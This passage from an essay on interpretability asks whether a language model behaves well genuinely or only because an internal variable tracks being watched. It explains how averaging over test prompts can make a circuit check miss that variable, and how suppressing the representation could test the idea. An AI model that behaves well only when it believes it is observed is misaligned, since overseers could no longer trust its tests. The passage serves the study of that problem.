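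At most one of the explanations can be true of the mechanism, but a faithfulness test may not show which, because researchers measure faithfulness on test inputs too. Suppose B is right, and the model contains a variable that is high whenever the input suggests that the model is being watched. That variable is always high in the tests. If researchers then check a circuit by replacing everything outside it with its average over the test prompts, the variable stays high whether or not the circuit includes it. A circuit that matches A and omits the variable could therefore get a perfect score. Averaging over the whole range of training text, as Gao's team does, is a better check. Most of that text has nothing to do with tests, so the variable would probably fall if the circuit omitted it.

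B implies that the model represents being watched and that its good behaviour depends on this representation, so researchers can look for the representation inside the model and suppress it, as in the fourth row of the table. If the model then misbehaves, they still have to rule out that they weakened its ethical restraint directly, which the Sonnet 4.5 experiment could not fully do. Careful comparisons with related directions could make B very likely.

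Researchers can confirm B by finding one mechanism and testing it. A is much harder to establish because it implies that no such mechanism exists anywhere in the model. The commenter on Gao's essay said that this kind of claim requires all the detail, and current methods recover only part of it. For now, an official who needs to know that A is true can get only indirect evidence, from failed searches for the mechanism and from good behaviour in tests that the model treated as real use.
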